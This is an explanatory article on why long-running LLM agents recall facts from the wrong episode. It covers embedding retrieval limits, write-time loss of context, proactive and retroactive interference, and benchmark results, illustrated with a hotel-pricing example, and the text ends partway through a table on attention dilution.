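# Recall from the wrong context in long-running LLM agents: how repeated entities and goals interfere with memory

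## What is recall from the wrong context?

An AI agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal, using software tools or talking with a user. Over a long job, it builds up records that repeatedly mention the same people, places, files or products, often for different purposes. Wrong-context recall happens when someone asks the agent for a fact from these records and it gives a similar one that belongs to a different goal, occasion or date. The error is hard to spot because the answer is a real fact from the records and is on topic.

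### One hotel, three prices

Suppose an agent plans a two-day trip with a user, and the same hotel comes up for both days. The time-ordered record of the agent's steps, messages and tool outputs is its trajectory. Here are the parts of it that matter:

| Step | Goal at that point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Plan Day 1 | The agent looks up the Harbour Hotel: $140 for Day 1 |
| 15 | Plan Day 1 | The user rejects the Harbour Hotel for Day 1 |
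| 48 | Plan Day 2 | The agent looks up the Harbour Hotel again: $165 for Day 2 |
| 95 | Plan Day 2 | The hotel raises its Day 2 price to $180 |
| 160 | Check the budget | The user asks what the Harbour Hotel costs on Day 2 |

An episode is a part of the trajectory that serves one goal or belongs to one occasion. Steps 12 and 15 belong to one episode, and steps 48 and 95 belong to another. The right answer at step 160 is $180, and the agent can get it wrong in at least four ways.

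If the agent answers $140, it has recalled from the wrong context. The step 12 record is a context distractor because it shares the hotel and topic with the question but is not valid for Day 2. An answer of $165 is for the right hotel and day but is stale, because a later value has replaced it. A miss, in which retrieval does not return the needed fact, shows up as a reply that the agent has no price on record. An answer of $150 is a fabrication, since that number appears nowhere in the trajectory.

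The $140 is still correct for Day 1, so deleting it would lose good information, whereas the $165 is useful only to someone who asks what the first quote was. This difference matters for repairs, because an agent that always trusts the newest record about the Harbour Hotel would answer the Day 2 question correctly but would wrongly answer $180 for Day 1. A check that only looks for the number anywhere in the trajectory's records would reject $150 but accept both $140 and $165.

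Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, use the same two facts, a hotel's price on Day 1 and on Day 2, to illustrate one type of question in CAME-Bench, their test set for agent memory. They point out that a hotel price is meaningful only with its conditions, such as the dates, location and room type. Decisions also depend on their conditions. The user rejected the Harbour Hotel for Day 1 only, and an agent that applies the rejection to Day 2 drops a hotel the user may still want.

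### How an agent stores and finds a fact

A language model's context window is the text it can read in a single call. If all 160 steps fit in the window, the agent can reread them, and any confusion between the three prices arises while the model reads. Often the steps do not fit, or the user comes back a week later and starts a new session. The agent then depends on external memory, a store outside the window where it writes records and later retrieves them. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) compares the window to human short-term memory and the external store to long-term memory.

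Context windows have grown enormously, so one might expect external memory to become unnecessary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues against this. A longer window does not keep anything from one session to the next, it does not pick out the relevant parts of months of history, and it offers no way to delete a record or restrict who sees it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, likewise separate three things that people tend to run together: how much text a model can read at once, how many steps a task needs, and whether information persists across steps or sessions. A system can have a huge window and still start every session blank. (Their vocabulary differs on one point. For them an episode is one complete attempt at a task, a usage they take from reinforcement learning, so the whole hotel conversation could be a single episode.)

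*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts the arrangement into a formula. In simplified notation, the agent's output $y$ at any one step comes from

$$y \sim \mathrm{LM}_\theta\big(x + \mathrm{search}(M, q)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{LM}_\theta$ is the language model with trained weights $\theta$, and $x$ is what the agent has just observed, together with any other state it carries. $M$ is the external memory at that moment, from which the search function retrieves records for the query $q$. The plus sign joins those records to $x$, often by pasting them into the prompt. The weights do not change when the agent learns the price of a hotel, so the stored price can affect the answer only if the search returns it. If the search returns the $140 and leaves out the $180, a model that interprets the same records better will not help, though an agent that notices something is missing can search again.

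We can divide the process into writing, retrieval and answering. *Agent Memory* (2026) divides it into seven stages. Ingestion, memory construction, storage and maintenance roughly correspond to writing. Retrieval is a single stage in both divisions, and prompt assembly and generation make up answering.

To write to memory, mem0, an open-source system examined in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), first uses a language model to extract facts from each session. It then compares each new fact with the five most similar stored facts and chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. In the hotel example, an update is correct at step 95, where $180 replaces $165, but would be a mistake at step 48, where $165 is the price for Day 2 and $140 is still the price for Day 1. If the extracted facts include the hotel and the price but not the day, the two cases look the same. The system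 may then overwrite a valid price, and no later search will find it.

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For a query $\mathbf{q}$ and a stored record $\mathbf{m}$,

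$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{m}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{m}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because length doesn't matter, and (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. Top-k retrieval scores the stored records against the query and returns the k highest. With k = 1, the agent gets only one price for the Harbour Hotel, which may be the wrong one. With k = 5, the setting for mem0 in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, all three prices may well come back. The reader, the model that writes the answer from the retrieved records, then has to choose between them.

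A failure at any of three stages can give the user the same $140 answer. The write stage may have left out the day, the search may have ranked the wrong record first, or the reader may have received the $180 figure and still chosen $140.

### Scoring an answer

Many questions about a trajectory have several correct items, and researchers score the answers with precision, recall and F1. Say the user considered three hotels for Day 2. Asked to list them, the agent names four, and two of those are right. Precision is the share of the named items that are correct, here 2/4 or 0.50. Recall, in this technical sense, is the share of the correct items that the agent named, here 2/3 or about 0.67. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower one:

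$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \approx 0.57$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues calculate these scores for each question and then average over the questions.

All four wrong answers about the Day 2 price score zero, so two systems with the same F1 can fail in different ways, one by mixing up days and the other by finding nothing. (An empty answer has a precision of 0/0, which counts as zero by convention.) An agent that hedges with "$140 or $180" gets a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, even though the user still does not know what to pay.

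### Interference from older and newer facts

Psychologists studied this kind of confusion in people long before LLM agents existed. *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) gives the example of a politician who first supports tax increases and later supports tax breaks. The earlier position may make the current one harder to recall. This is proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information. In retroactive interference, newer information disrupts recall of older information, so the later position may make the original one harder to recall.

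Proactive and retroactive interference describe a direction in time, which is separate from whether an answer is wrong-context or stale. When the question is about the current Day 2 price of $180, answering $140 or $165 would fit proactive interference, because both prices are older. If the user asks about Day 1 and the agent gives the Day 2 price, the error would fit retroactive interference.

One wrong answer does not establish interference, though, because the agent might have failed anyway. MacLeod notes in *Interference theory*, a history of the subject, that the word often simply means an observed impairment of memory, and measuring an impairment requires a comparison. In the standard experiment, people learn the word pair *house–rent* and later *house–lease*, then have to recall the word paired with *house* in the second list. A control condition uses unrelated words in the first list,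 and the drop in recall relative to this control is the interference. Psychologists write the test condition as A–B, A–D (or A–B, A–C), because the cue stays the same while the response changes. The same test on an agent would use the hotel as the cue and its successive prices as the responses.

For the first half of the twentieth century, most of this research concerned retroactive interference. Benton Underwood shifted the emphasis in 1957. As MacLeod recounts, Underwood collected the studies he could find that tested people on a final list 24 hours after they learned it, and where he could tell how many lists they had learned before. The more lists people had already learned, the worse they remembered the last one. Underwood concluded that psychologists had overestimated the ordinary rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because their subjects had nearly always learned other lists first.

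Agent researchers also borrow the principle of encoding specificity, which Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out in 1973. It holds that recall depends on the match between a retrieval cue and the conditions under which a person stored the memory. *Aging and Memory as Discrimination* (Badham, Poirier and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic demonstration, in which people who had studied the pair *train–black* recalled *black* better with the cue *train* than with *white*, although *white* has a much stronger everyday link to *black*. Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite the 1973 paper when they argue for better retrieval cues in agents. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also cites it, and proposes storing each memory together with its circumstances.

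But a closer match helps only if it separates the target from its rivals, as Badham and colleagues stress. They cite an experiment in which the extra cue "a four-footed animal" did not help people, because every target was a four-footed animal. In another, a cue that belonged to two targets slowed people down, even though it restored more of the original scene. Their own experiments found the same pattern in younger and older adults. By this reasoning, adding "Harbour Hotel" and "price" to a query does not help choose among the three price records. Adding "Day 2" rules out the $140 record, but only their order in time separates the $165 and $180 records.

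The comparison with people supplies good test designs. *Unable to Forget* (2025) and *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) both adapt the word-pair experiment to language models, and the second scores the two directions of interference separately for 39 models. Unlike an ordinary conversation log, such a test lets researchers vary the number of competing facts while keeping everything else fixed. *Unable to Forget* also suggests that if repeating the old pair strengthens the interference, as it typically does in people, this is evidence that the model's associations behave like human working memory.

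Human-like error curves are a reason to test language models this way, but they do not show that the models remember as people do. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that computational models with incompatible assumptions can produce the same memory phenomena. In its own tests, language models made human-like errors in recognition tasks, where they had to tell whether an item was on a list, but their recall was nearly perfect. People often do worse at recall than at recognition. MacLeod reports that Heine, in 1914, found robust retroactive interference in recall and none in recognition, although a 1947 study did find some in recognition.

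### Different names for overlapping failures

Research on agent memory has no settled vocabulary, and its terms refer to different points in the process. "Context-mismatched evidence" refers to what the search returns. "Context collapse", Yang, Kan and colleagues' term, refers to stored memories losing the circumstances needed to judge whether they apply. "Interference" refers to an effect on accuracy. "Contamination" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. The retrieval measure contamination@k is the share of queries whose top k records contain both a current and an outdated version of the queried fact. Yang, Jiang and colleagues use "contamination" in its older machine-learning sense, for test material that has leaked into a model's training data.

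| Name | What it refers to | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| Context-mismatched evidence (Yang, Jiang and colleagues) | Retrieved records about a similar entity or fact, from another goal or under other constraints | Context distractors; wrong-context recall if one of them becomes the answer |
| Context collapse (Yang, Kan and colleagues) | Loss of the surrounding context, so that valid and invalid memories compete as evidence | A cause of wrong-context recall, and of stale answers where the lost context is the date; distinct from a simple miss |
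| Interference (*Unable to Forget*; *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*) | Worse recall of one fact because of related facts before or after it | Proactive or retroactive interference, depending on the direction |
| Contamination, in retrieval | Current and outdated versions of a fact together in the top k | Contamination@k; a stale answer if the reader picks the outdated version |

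## Why does similarity search return the wrong episode?

A query to external memory usually names an entity and an attribute, such as the Harbour Hotel and its price. Every record about that price matches closely, so the search must pick out the right one by a small detail such as "Day 2". That detail helps only if the record still contains it and the embedding reflects it. Otherwise, the matching records are ranked almost at random.

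### Twenty equally good matches

Suppose an LLM agent at a travel agency has priced the Harbour Hotel for 20 trips and keeps one record for each. A user asks about one of those trips, but all 20 records match the query equally well, so incidental differences in wording decide their order. The right record has a 5% chance of ranking first and a 25% chance of ranking in the top five. If the agent retrieves five records, it therefore has a 75% chance of getting five real prices that all belong to other trips. Repeating the query does not help, because the same query and records produce the same order every time.

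Now suppose the right record scores slightly higher because it shares the trip's dates with the query. One can picture the ranking as a raffle in which each of the 19 rivals holds one ticket and the right record holds $w$ tickets. The first ticket drawn decides first place, the winner leaves the raffle, and the next draw decides second place. Then

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{w}{w + 19}, \qquad P(\text{top five}) = 1 - \prod_{j=15}^{19} \frac{j}{j + w}, \qquad w = e^{\delta / s}$$

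Here $\delta$ is the right record's lead in cosine similarity, and $s$ measures how widely wording alone scatters the scores. (The formula is exact if the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail.) With an illustrative $s$ of 0.02, the chances are:

| Lead in cosine similarity | Tickets | Right record first | Right record in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 25% |
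| 0.02 | 2.7 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.04 | 7.4 | 28% | 84% |
| 0.06 | 20.1 | 51% | 98% |

Even a lead of 0.04 in similarity score raises the right record's chance of ranking first more than fivefold. With a lead of 0.06, the right record is almost always in the top five but ranks first only about half the time, so the reader still has to pick it out from four other records. If differences in wording spread the scores twice as widely, the right record would need twice the lead for the same odds.

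The odds also worsen as the agent keeps working. With 100 equal matches instead of 20, the right record reaches the top five only 5% of the time. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, prove a general version of this for memories that rank by semantic similarity. In their model, the chance that a fact remains retrievable is

$$R = e^{-\mu \Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the expected number of records that have arrived since, and $\mu$ is the chance that a new record lands close enough to compete. If 1% of new records compete, the fact has a 37% chance of surviving 100 arrivals and a 5% chance of surviving 300. This is a harsh model, because a single close competitor counts as the end of the fact, while in the raffle the right record can still win.

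Barman and colleagues stress that their theorem proves interference exists but does not establish its size. The theorem also does not cover systems that keep an exact record of episodes or check results against explicit rules, such as a date filter. In their experiments, a keyword search called BM25, which scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight, showed no forgetting. They argue that it gave up usefulness to achieve this, since its results agreed with cosine similarity on only 15.5% of queries. But that figure treats cosine similarity as the standard, and cosine similarity may itself be wrong about which of 20 trips a price belongs to.

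### What embeddings separate poorly

The details that distinguish episodes are often numbers, such as dates, versions and amounts. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task that depends on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. The proposed explanation is that training rewards a model for capturing the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph, which a changed digit hardly affects. The Day 1 and Day 2 records would then get almost the same score for a query about Day 2.

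Embeddings can also omit names and events. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) matched short phrases against image captions and found that embeddings often missed a specific entity or event that the caption mentioned. Larger models missed them too. Training on suitable examples helped a lot, and a model with 0.1 billion parameters then beat the best one with 7 billion, but an embedding that emphasises fine details can represent the overall meaning less well.

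Legal contracts are a hard test for similarity search because many are nearly identical apart from the parties and dates. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched passages from 362 documents, including such contracts. Over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. Drawing passages at random from 362 equally long documents would give about 99.7%, so the search was at most a few points better than chance.

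Reuter and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to embedding each passage in isolation. A confidentiality clause does not repeat the names of the parties, so its vector contains no information about which contract it came from. When they added a summary of the source document, about 150 characters long, to the start of every passage, the system retrieved far fewer passages from the wrong document, although non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies remained difficult. A generic summary worked better than one that legal experts had helped to design.

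A shared name can cause the same error even when the texts have little else in common. *HiKEY* (2026) describes searches that selected the wrong Wikipedia article because several articles mention "Apollo". Further passages from the wrong article then reinforced the mistake. An agent could similarly retrieve the wrong episode if that episode mentions the Harbour Hotel in every other sentence and the relevant one mentions it once.

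Dury (2026), in *Predictive Associative Memory*, tested a case where similarity carries no information about the episode. In a synthetic world of rooms, the task was to tell pairs of states that had occurred close together in time from pairs that had not. For pairs that spanned two rooms, cosine similarity scored the true pair above the false one 50.3% of the time, while a small network trained on the order of events did so 84.9% of the time. This shows that the order of events can identify which states occurred together even when similarity can't. However, Dury chose these pairs because similarity was uninformative there, and tested the network on associations it had already seen, so the result doesn't measure how often real agents encounter such cases.

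There is also a mathematical limit on what a single vector per record can do. Suppose a memory holds $n$ records, and every possible set of $k$ records should be the top $k$ for some query, ahead of all the others by a score margin of $2\gamma$. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the embedding then needs at least

$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

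dimensions. For 1,000 records and a margin of 0.2, the minimum is 23 dimensions for sets of ten and 135 for sets of 100. Most embeddings have several hundred dimensions or more, so the bound alone does not explain why an agent confuses 20 hotel prices. It concerns unusual combinations of records and would matter more for a request such as "every hotel I rejected on price but liked for its location".

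Real models fail well before they reach the bound. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short lists of things people like and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct people. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct people within their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 people, the models could not reliably place both correct people in the top 20. Twelve dimensions are enough to solve that version perfectly, so the failure there comes from how trained models use their dimensions.

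BM25 scored almost perfectly on the original questions. After the researchers replaced the items in the lists with synonyms, its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 lists and 1,000 questions in one prompt. So the texts contained the answers, but compressing each text into one vector made them hard to find. This is a reason for an agent to retrieve many candidates and have a model reread them, provided that the right record is among them.

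Estimates of how many dimensions an embedding really uses depend on the method. In *The Price of Meaning*, they range from about 11 to about 158 for one model. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) finds substantial interference only below about 100 dimensions, but argues that models with a nominal 384 to 1,024 are still at risk because most of the variation lies in far fewer. The model in *The Price of Meaning* would be at risk if the estimate of 11 is right, but not if the estimate of 158 is.

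### What a record loses when the agent writes it

No embedding can reflect a detail that the record no longer contains. Many systems store summaries or short extracted facts in place of the original conversation, and the model that writes them has to guess what future questions will need. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists what tends to disappear: exact values, rejected options, negations, units and dates. It states the problem as an inequality from information theory,

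$$I(A; Z) \leq I(A; X)$$

where $X$ is the original text, $Z$ is the compressed record, $A$ is the answer to a later question, and $I$ measures how much one reveals about another. Rewriting can make information easier to find, but it cannot add any about the answer.

The details on that list also tie a fact to its episode. "The user rejected the Harbour Hotel for Day 1" may become "The user does not want the Harbour Hotel", which is easy to retrieve but wrong for Day 2. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, where "Please use type hints everywhere" loses its scope when it becomes a note that the user prefers type hints. In a synthetic test of such instructions, memory based on summaries gave exactly the right answer 14.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% when the agent retrieved the original wording.

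To measure the effect on longer conversations, An kept the search method and the answering model fixed and changed only whether the memory stored extracted facts or verbatim chunks of 512 characters. The questions came from two standard test sets, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. LoCoMo has ten long synthetic conversations, each between two speakers over many dated sessions. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

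| Stored in memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |

Chunks are longer than extracted facts, so the reader saw more text with chunks, but retrieving 60 facts raised the LoCoMo score only to 29.2%. An examined 58 questions that were answered correctly with chunks but incorrectly with facts. For 29.3% of them, the needed information was missing from the extracted records. For another 39.7%, it appeared only in a raw-text field, not as a separate fact. When the extracted facts were stored alongside the chunks, the LoCoMo score was 42.5%, so the damage came from replacing the original text. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared extraction strategies and found a compatible result. Selective extraction helped slightly with finding individual facts, but broader extraction better preserved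 the context needed to answer questions.

Extraction can also separate a complete fact from its context. "It went up to $180" makes sense next to the message about Day 2 but means little on its own. *EnSIMem* (2026) notes that records are hard to interpret without the episode they came from, and that the episode itself is hard to find unless it has a searchable record.

A knowledge graph, which stores entities as nodes and the relations between them as links, adds another risk when it merges mentions of an entity from different episodes. In *H-Mem* (2026), a new mention joins an existing node if the name matches and the type is compatible. *MindMemOS* (2026) likewise merges each matched entity with the version already in its graph. Merging the Harbour Hotel of Day 1 with the Harbour Hotel of Day 2 is correct, because they are the same hotel. But if the price and the rejection then become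 properties of the hotel in general, nothing shows which day they apply to. To guard against this, *H-Mem* links each node to the original passages and puts dates on relations, while *MindMemOS* keeps a separate node for every episode. A graph that summarises whole groups of nodes has less protection. GraphRAG is one such system, and An found that its summary layer lost the dates of individual messages.

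Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeMem*, traced 27 wrong answers from several memory systems back to the original conversations. The recurring causes included failed searches, dates that extraction had dropped or shifted, irrelevant records that came in through links, and qualifiers lost in summaries. A single wrong answer often had more than one cause. They describe three cases in detail:

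- **The beer at McGee's bar.** The correct answer was stout and lager. The system CAM had left "McGee's" and "lager" out of its summary and discarded the original passage, so its answer was "stout and light beers".
- **John's gaming equipment.** A-Mem had stored the headphones, the mouse and the desk correctly. Its search returned only part of this, and the answer missed two of the three items.
- **The new member of Nate's family.** CompassMem had stored that Nate introduced his new dog, Max. Its search selected no records, and it answered that the conversation did not mention this.

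Only the first case lost information at write time, so it is the only one that a better search could not have fixed. None of the three clearly shows recall from the wrong context, but the dropped and shifted dates are more relevant to that error because a record without a reliable date can be mistaken for one from another occasion. Cui and colleagues chose the examples to promote their own system, which stores every message unchanged and answered all three correctly, so the cases show how losses happen but not how common they are.

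The drawback of keeping everything is that the distractors stay in the store too. LoCoMo includes 446 questions with a false premise, which a system should refuse to answer. In An's experiment, the system that stored verbatim chunks refused only 6.5% of them, and the one that stored extracted facts refused 15.0%. The chunks supplied a related fact, and the reader model gave it as the answer. *EdgeMem* also stores the original wording, yet it refused 92.57% of these questions. Its reader model was told to use only the evidence and otherwise to say that the conversation does not mention the answer. These strict instructions also made it refuse 28.0% of the questions that did have an answer.

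### How often a distractor comes first

Lost context and weak ranking combine in what Yang, Kan and colleagues call context collapse, where memories that have lost their time, participants or task state compete as evidence. They attribute this to the common assumption in memory systems that a stored fragment can serve as evidence for any later query it resembles.

To count such cases, they examined SimpleMem, a system that compresses dialogue into self-contained records and searches them by meaning, keywords and metadata. They used LoCoMo questions for which they had verified the one record that supports the answer. A retrieved record counted as a context distractor if it met all of these conditions:

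1. It was not the verified record.
2. It shared a person, entity, topic or keyword with the question or with the verified record.
3. Its time or session did not match.

The headline figures come from a "context-confusable" subset, which contains only questions for which SimpleMem had already retrieved at least one distractor in its top five. Rates from a subset chosen this way are not base rates. The selection removed very few questions, however, and the rates for all verified questions are almost the same:

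| Language model | Distractor ranked first, confusable subset | Distractor ranked first, all verified questions | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.66% | 42.73% | 1,482 of 1,514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.88% | 44.16% | 1,443 of 1,499 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.14% | 52.23% | 1,450 of 1,503 |

The broad definition of a distractor is a more serious limit than the selection. A LoCoMo conversation has two speakers, so a large share of its records will mention a person named in the question, and any of those from another session can count as a distractor. A record from a later session that repeats the correct answer could also count. On average, more than three of SimpleMem's top five records met the definition. The figures therefore measure how often a related record from another session outranks the verified one, whether or not it would mislead the reader. Even a misleading record in first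 place may not cause a wrong answer, because the reader sees several other records.

All three language models were tested with the same embedding model. The language model wrote the records and analysed the queries, and distractors ranked first about ten percentage points more often with the weakest model than with the strongest. This suggests that part of the ranking problem arises before the search, from how clearly the language model identifies the occasion in the records and the query.

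## Why do models confuse similar facts that are all in the prompt?

Even when the prompt lists all three Harbour Hotel prices in order, the model still has to choose between them. A person who wanted the latest price would look at the last line, and language models rarely make mistakes with only three values. But when researchers gave them hundreds of values for the same item, most of the models available in 2025 failed badly, often by returning an outdated value.

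### Hundreds of updates in one prompt

*Unable to Forget* turns the word-pair experiment into a test called PI-LLM. The prompt contains a stream of updates to a set of keys. Each key is a category, such as "tools", and each update gives it a new value from that category, such as "plunger" and later "hammer". The model must then report the current value of every key. The main experiment had 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each. The researchers shuffled the updates together but never updated the same key twice in a row. The prompt named the keys before and after the stream.

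At 400 updates per key, the stream has 18,400 entries, and only the last update to each of the 46 keys is a right answer. These 46 entries are all near the end. In a random shuffle, about 45 other entries follow a key's last update on average, and a program reading backwards would typically find every answer within about 200 entries.

The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and the tests ended in May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly with the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 200 to 400. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

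In the PI-LLM test, each update replaces the previous value. With few updates, the models' wrong answers tended to be values from just before the final one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much further back, and with the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Because each update replaces the last, the test covers stale answers but not facts that remain valid for another goal.

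More updates also make the prompt longer, and length alone could hurt accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Accuracy again fell log-linearly as that number grew. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when it had to report two keys and under 5% when it had to report all 46. Only the number of answers the model had to find for a single reply changed, so neither prompt length nor the number of competing older values (124 or 349 per key) can explain the drop.

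This control is encouraging for agents because Maverick almost always picked out the latest of at least 125 values when it had only two keys to report. A request for one hotel price is closer to that case than to the 46-key one. But the prompt listed the keys that would matter before the stream began, whereas an agent at step 48 has not yet received the question the user will ask at step 160.

Two other variations complicate the picture:

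- **Fixed order.** When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a shuffled one, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed to nearly zero. The smooth log-linear decline therefore depends partly on the shuffling.
- **Longer values.** With 20 updates per key, the researchers joined several words together to make each value longer. Going from one word to ten pushed every model below 40%. They attribute this to the same limited capacity to resist interference, but a ten-word string is also harder to copy exactly, with or without rivals.

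In a regression on 30 open models, a model's size predicted how well it resisted interference, but the length of its context window did not. Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation between models.

### Telling the model to forget

People can partly discard old information when told to. To see whether models can too, the researchers inserted a sentence late in the stream telling the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. When models made errors, they now tended to return values from just before the instruction. Perhaps naming the key again made that part of the stream more prominent, although the experiment did not test this.

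Other wording helped just as little. The researchers told models to pay attention to what followed, announced that a new session was starting, or asked them to work out where the answer would be before giving it. When asked, the models correctly replied that it would be at the end, but they were no better at finding it. Versions that reason step by step beat their ordinary counterparts in only one of four comparisons. Beyond about 100 updates, most of the reasoning versions ran out of room for their reasoning before they could answer.

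A staged conversation worked much better. With 120 updates left, the researchers inserted a question about the current values, a made-up assistant reply, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it previously had with 30 to 45. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated, but the decline started later.

The trick works by making the model discount everything before the staged reply. This is fine when all the older values are obsolete, but in the hotel conversation it would also make the Day 1 price harder to recall.

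### Asking for the first value instead of the last

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* uses a similar stream of 46 categories, each appearing between 3 and 300 times, and asks for either the first or the last value of each category. The input is the same for both questions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the question.

Across 39 models, average accuracy on first values was 96.0% at 50 appearances, then fell to 72.9% at 100, 45.5% at 200 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy on last values fell from 94% at 3 appearances to 3% at 300. All 39 models did better on first values overall. Proactive interference therefore did more harm than retroactive interference, whereas comparable experiments on people usually find the opposite. This pattern is worse for an agent than the reverse would be, since users ask for a hotel's current price more often than for the first price quoted.

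The layout of the stream may explain part of the gap. The stream appears to start with one value for each of the 46 categories, with only the later values shuffled. If so, the first values form a block at the start, while the last values are scattered among outdated ones near the end. A fairer comparison would also end the stream with a block of 46 final values.

To summarise each model in one number per question, the paper takes the area under its accuracy curve:

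$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\; d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big)$$

$A(N)$ is the accuracy in percent when each category appears $N$ times, and the logarithm gives the step from 3 to 30 roughly as much weight as the step from 30 to 300. A model that never made a mistake would score about 188. Here are some of the results:

| Model | First values | Last values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
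| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus is nearly balanced, while o1 has one of the largest gaps. But some of these numbers are inconsistent. The paper lists GPT-5's accuracy on first values as 100% at 3 appearances and 38% at 300. The researchers measured accuracy at six levels, and the simplest way to calculate an area from those six points is to join them with straight lines. Even if GPT-5 had been perfect up to 200 appearances, the fall to 38% at 300 would lower its score by 5.4 points to about 182, not 186.4. Unless the researchers joined the points in an unusual way, either the 38% or the 186.4 is wrong.

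Other entries look odd too. Llama 3.2 3B has 0% accuracy on first values at 3 appearances and 76% at 300, as if interference had helped it. Five models from three companies have the same score of 162.5. o1's score of 22.0 on last values is what the straight-line method gives a model with 100% accuracy at 3 appearances and 0% from 10 upwards. It would be strange for a model to fail completely at 10 appearances when it can recall first values perfectly at 300. o1 may have run out of room for its reasoning, as reasoning models did in PI-LLM, so its gap is weak evidence about interference. The overall result is more reliable, because the average gap is 69.5 points and a few bad entries could not reverse it.

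The paper argues that models are weak on last values because of how transformers, the type of neural network behind all 39 models, pay attention to text. This may not fully explain the weakness, because the seven Claude models in the paper's table take the top seven places on last values. The other models are transformers too, so something in how Anthropic built or trained its models seems to matter.

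The claims about model size are also unreliable. Parameter count explained 49% of the variation in scores on first values but only 6% on last values, which conflicts with the finding in PI-LLM that larger models resist proactive interference better. But many of the parameter counts are guesses. The table lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although the smaller versions presumably have far fewer.

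The researchers also sorted 15,162 wrong answers by type, this time from 54 models, including 15 with incomplete results:

| Type of error | First value asked | Last value asked |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Invented value | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When a model gave a wrong value, it was almost always a real one from the right category. If the same holds for agents, confusing two prices of one hotel is a much bigger risk than confusing two hotels. Invented values were rare, which contradicts PI-LLM, where they became common at high loads. The two papers define an invented value slightly differently, but that cannot explain much of the disagreement, because values from other categories were also rare.

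More than 97% of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty. Accuracy on last values also varied widely between sessions, each of which used a fresh random stream. At 200 or more appearances, it could exceed 85% in one session and fall below 5% in the next, so someone who tried a model once or twice could easily conclude that it had no problem.

### How rivals dilute attention

Models may confuse similar facts partly because of how attention divides weight among tokens. When a transformer processes a question, it scores every earlier token on how well it matches. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The weights always add up to 1, so each additional similar fact reduces the weight on the correct one.

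As an illustration, suppose there are $N$ matching entries, made up of one target and $N - 1$ rivals. The rivals all have the same score, and the target's score is higher by a margin of $d$. If we ignore all other text, the target's weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-d}}$$

| Margin $d$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
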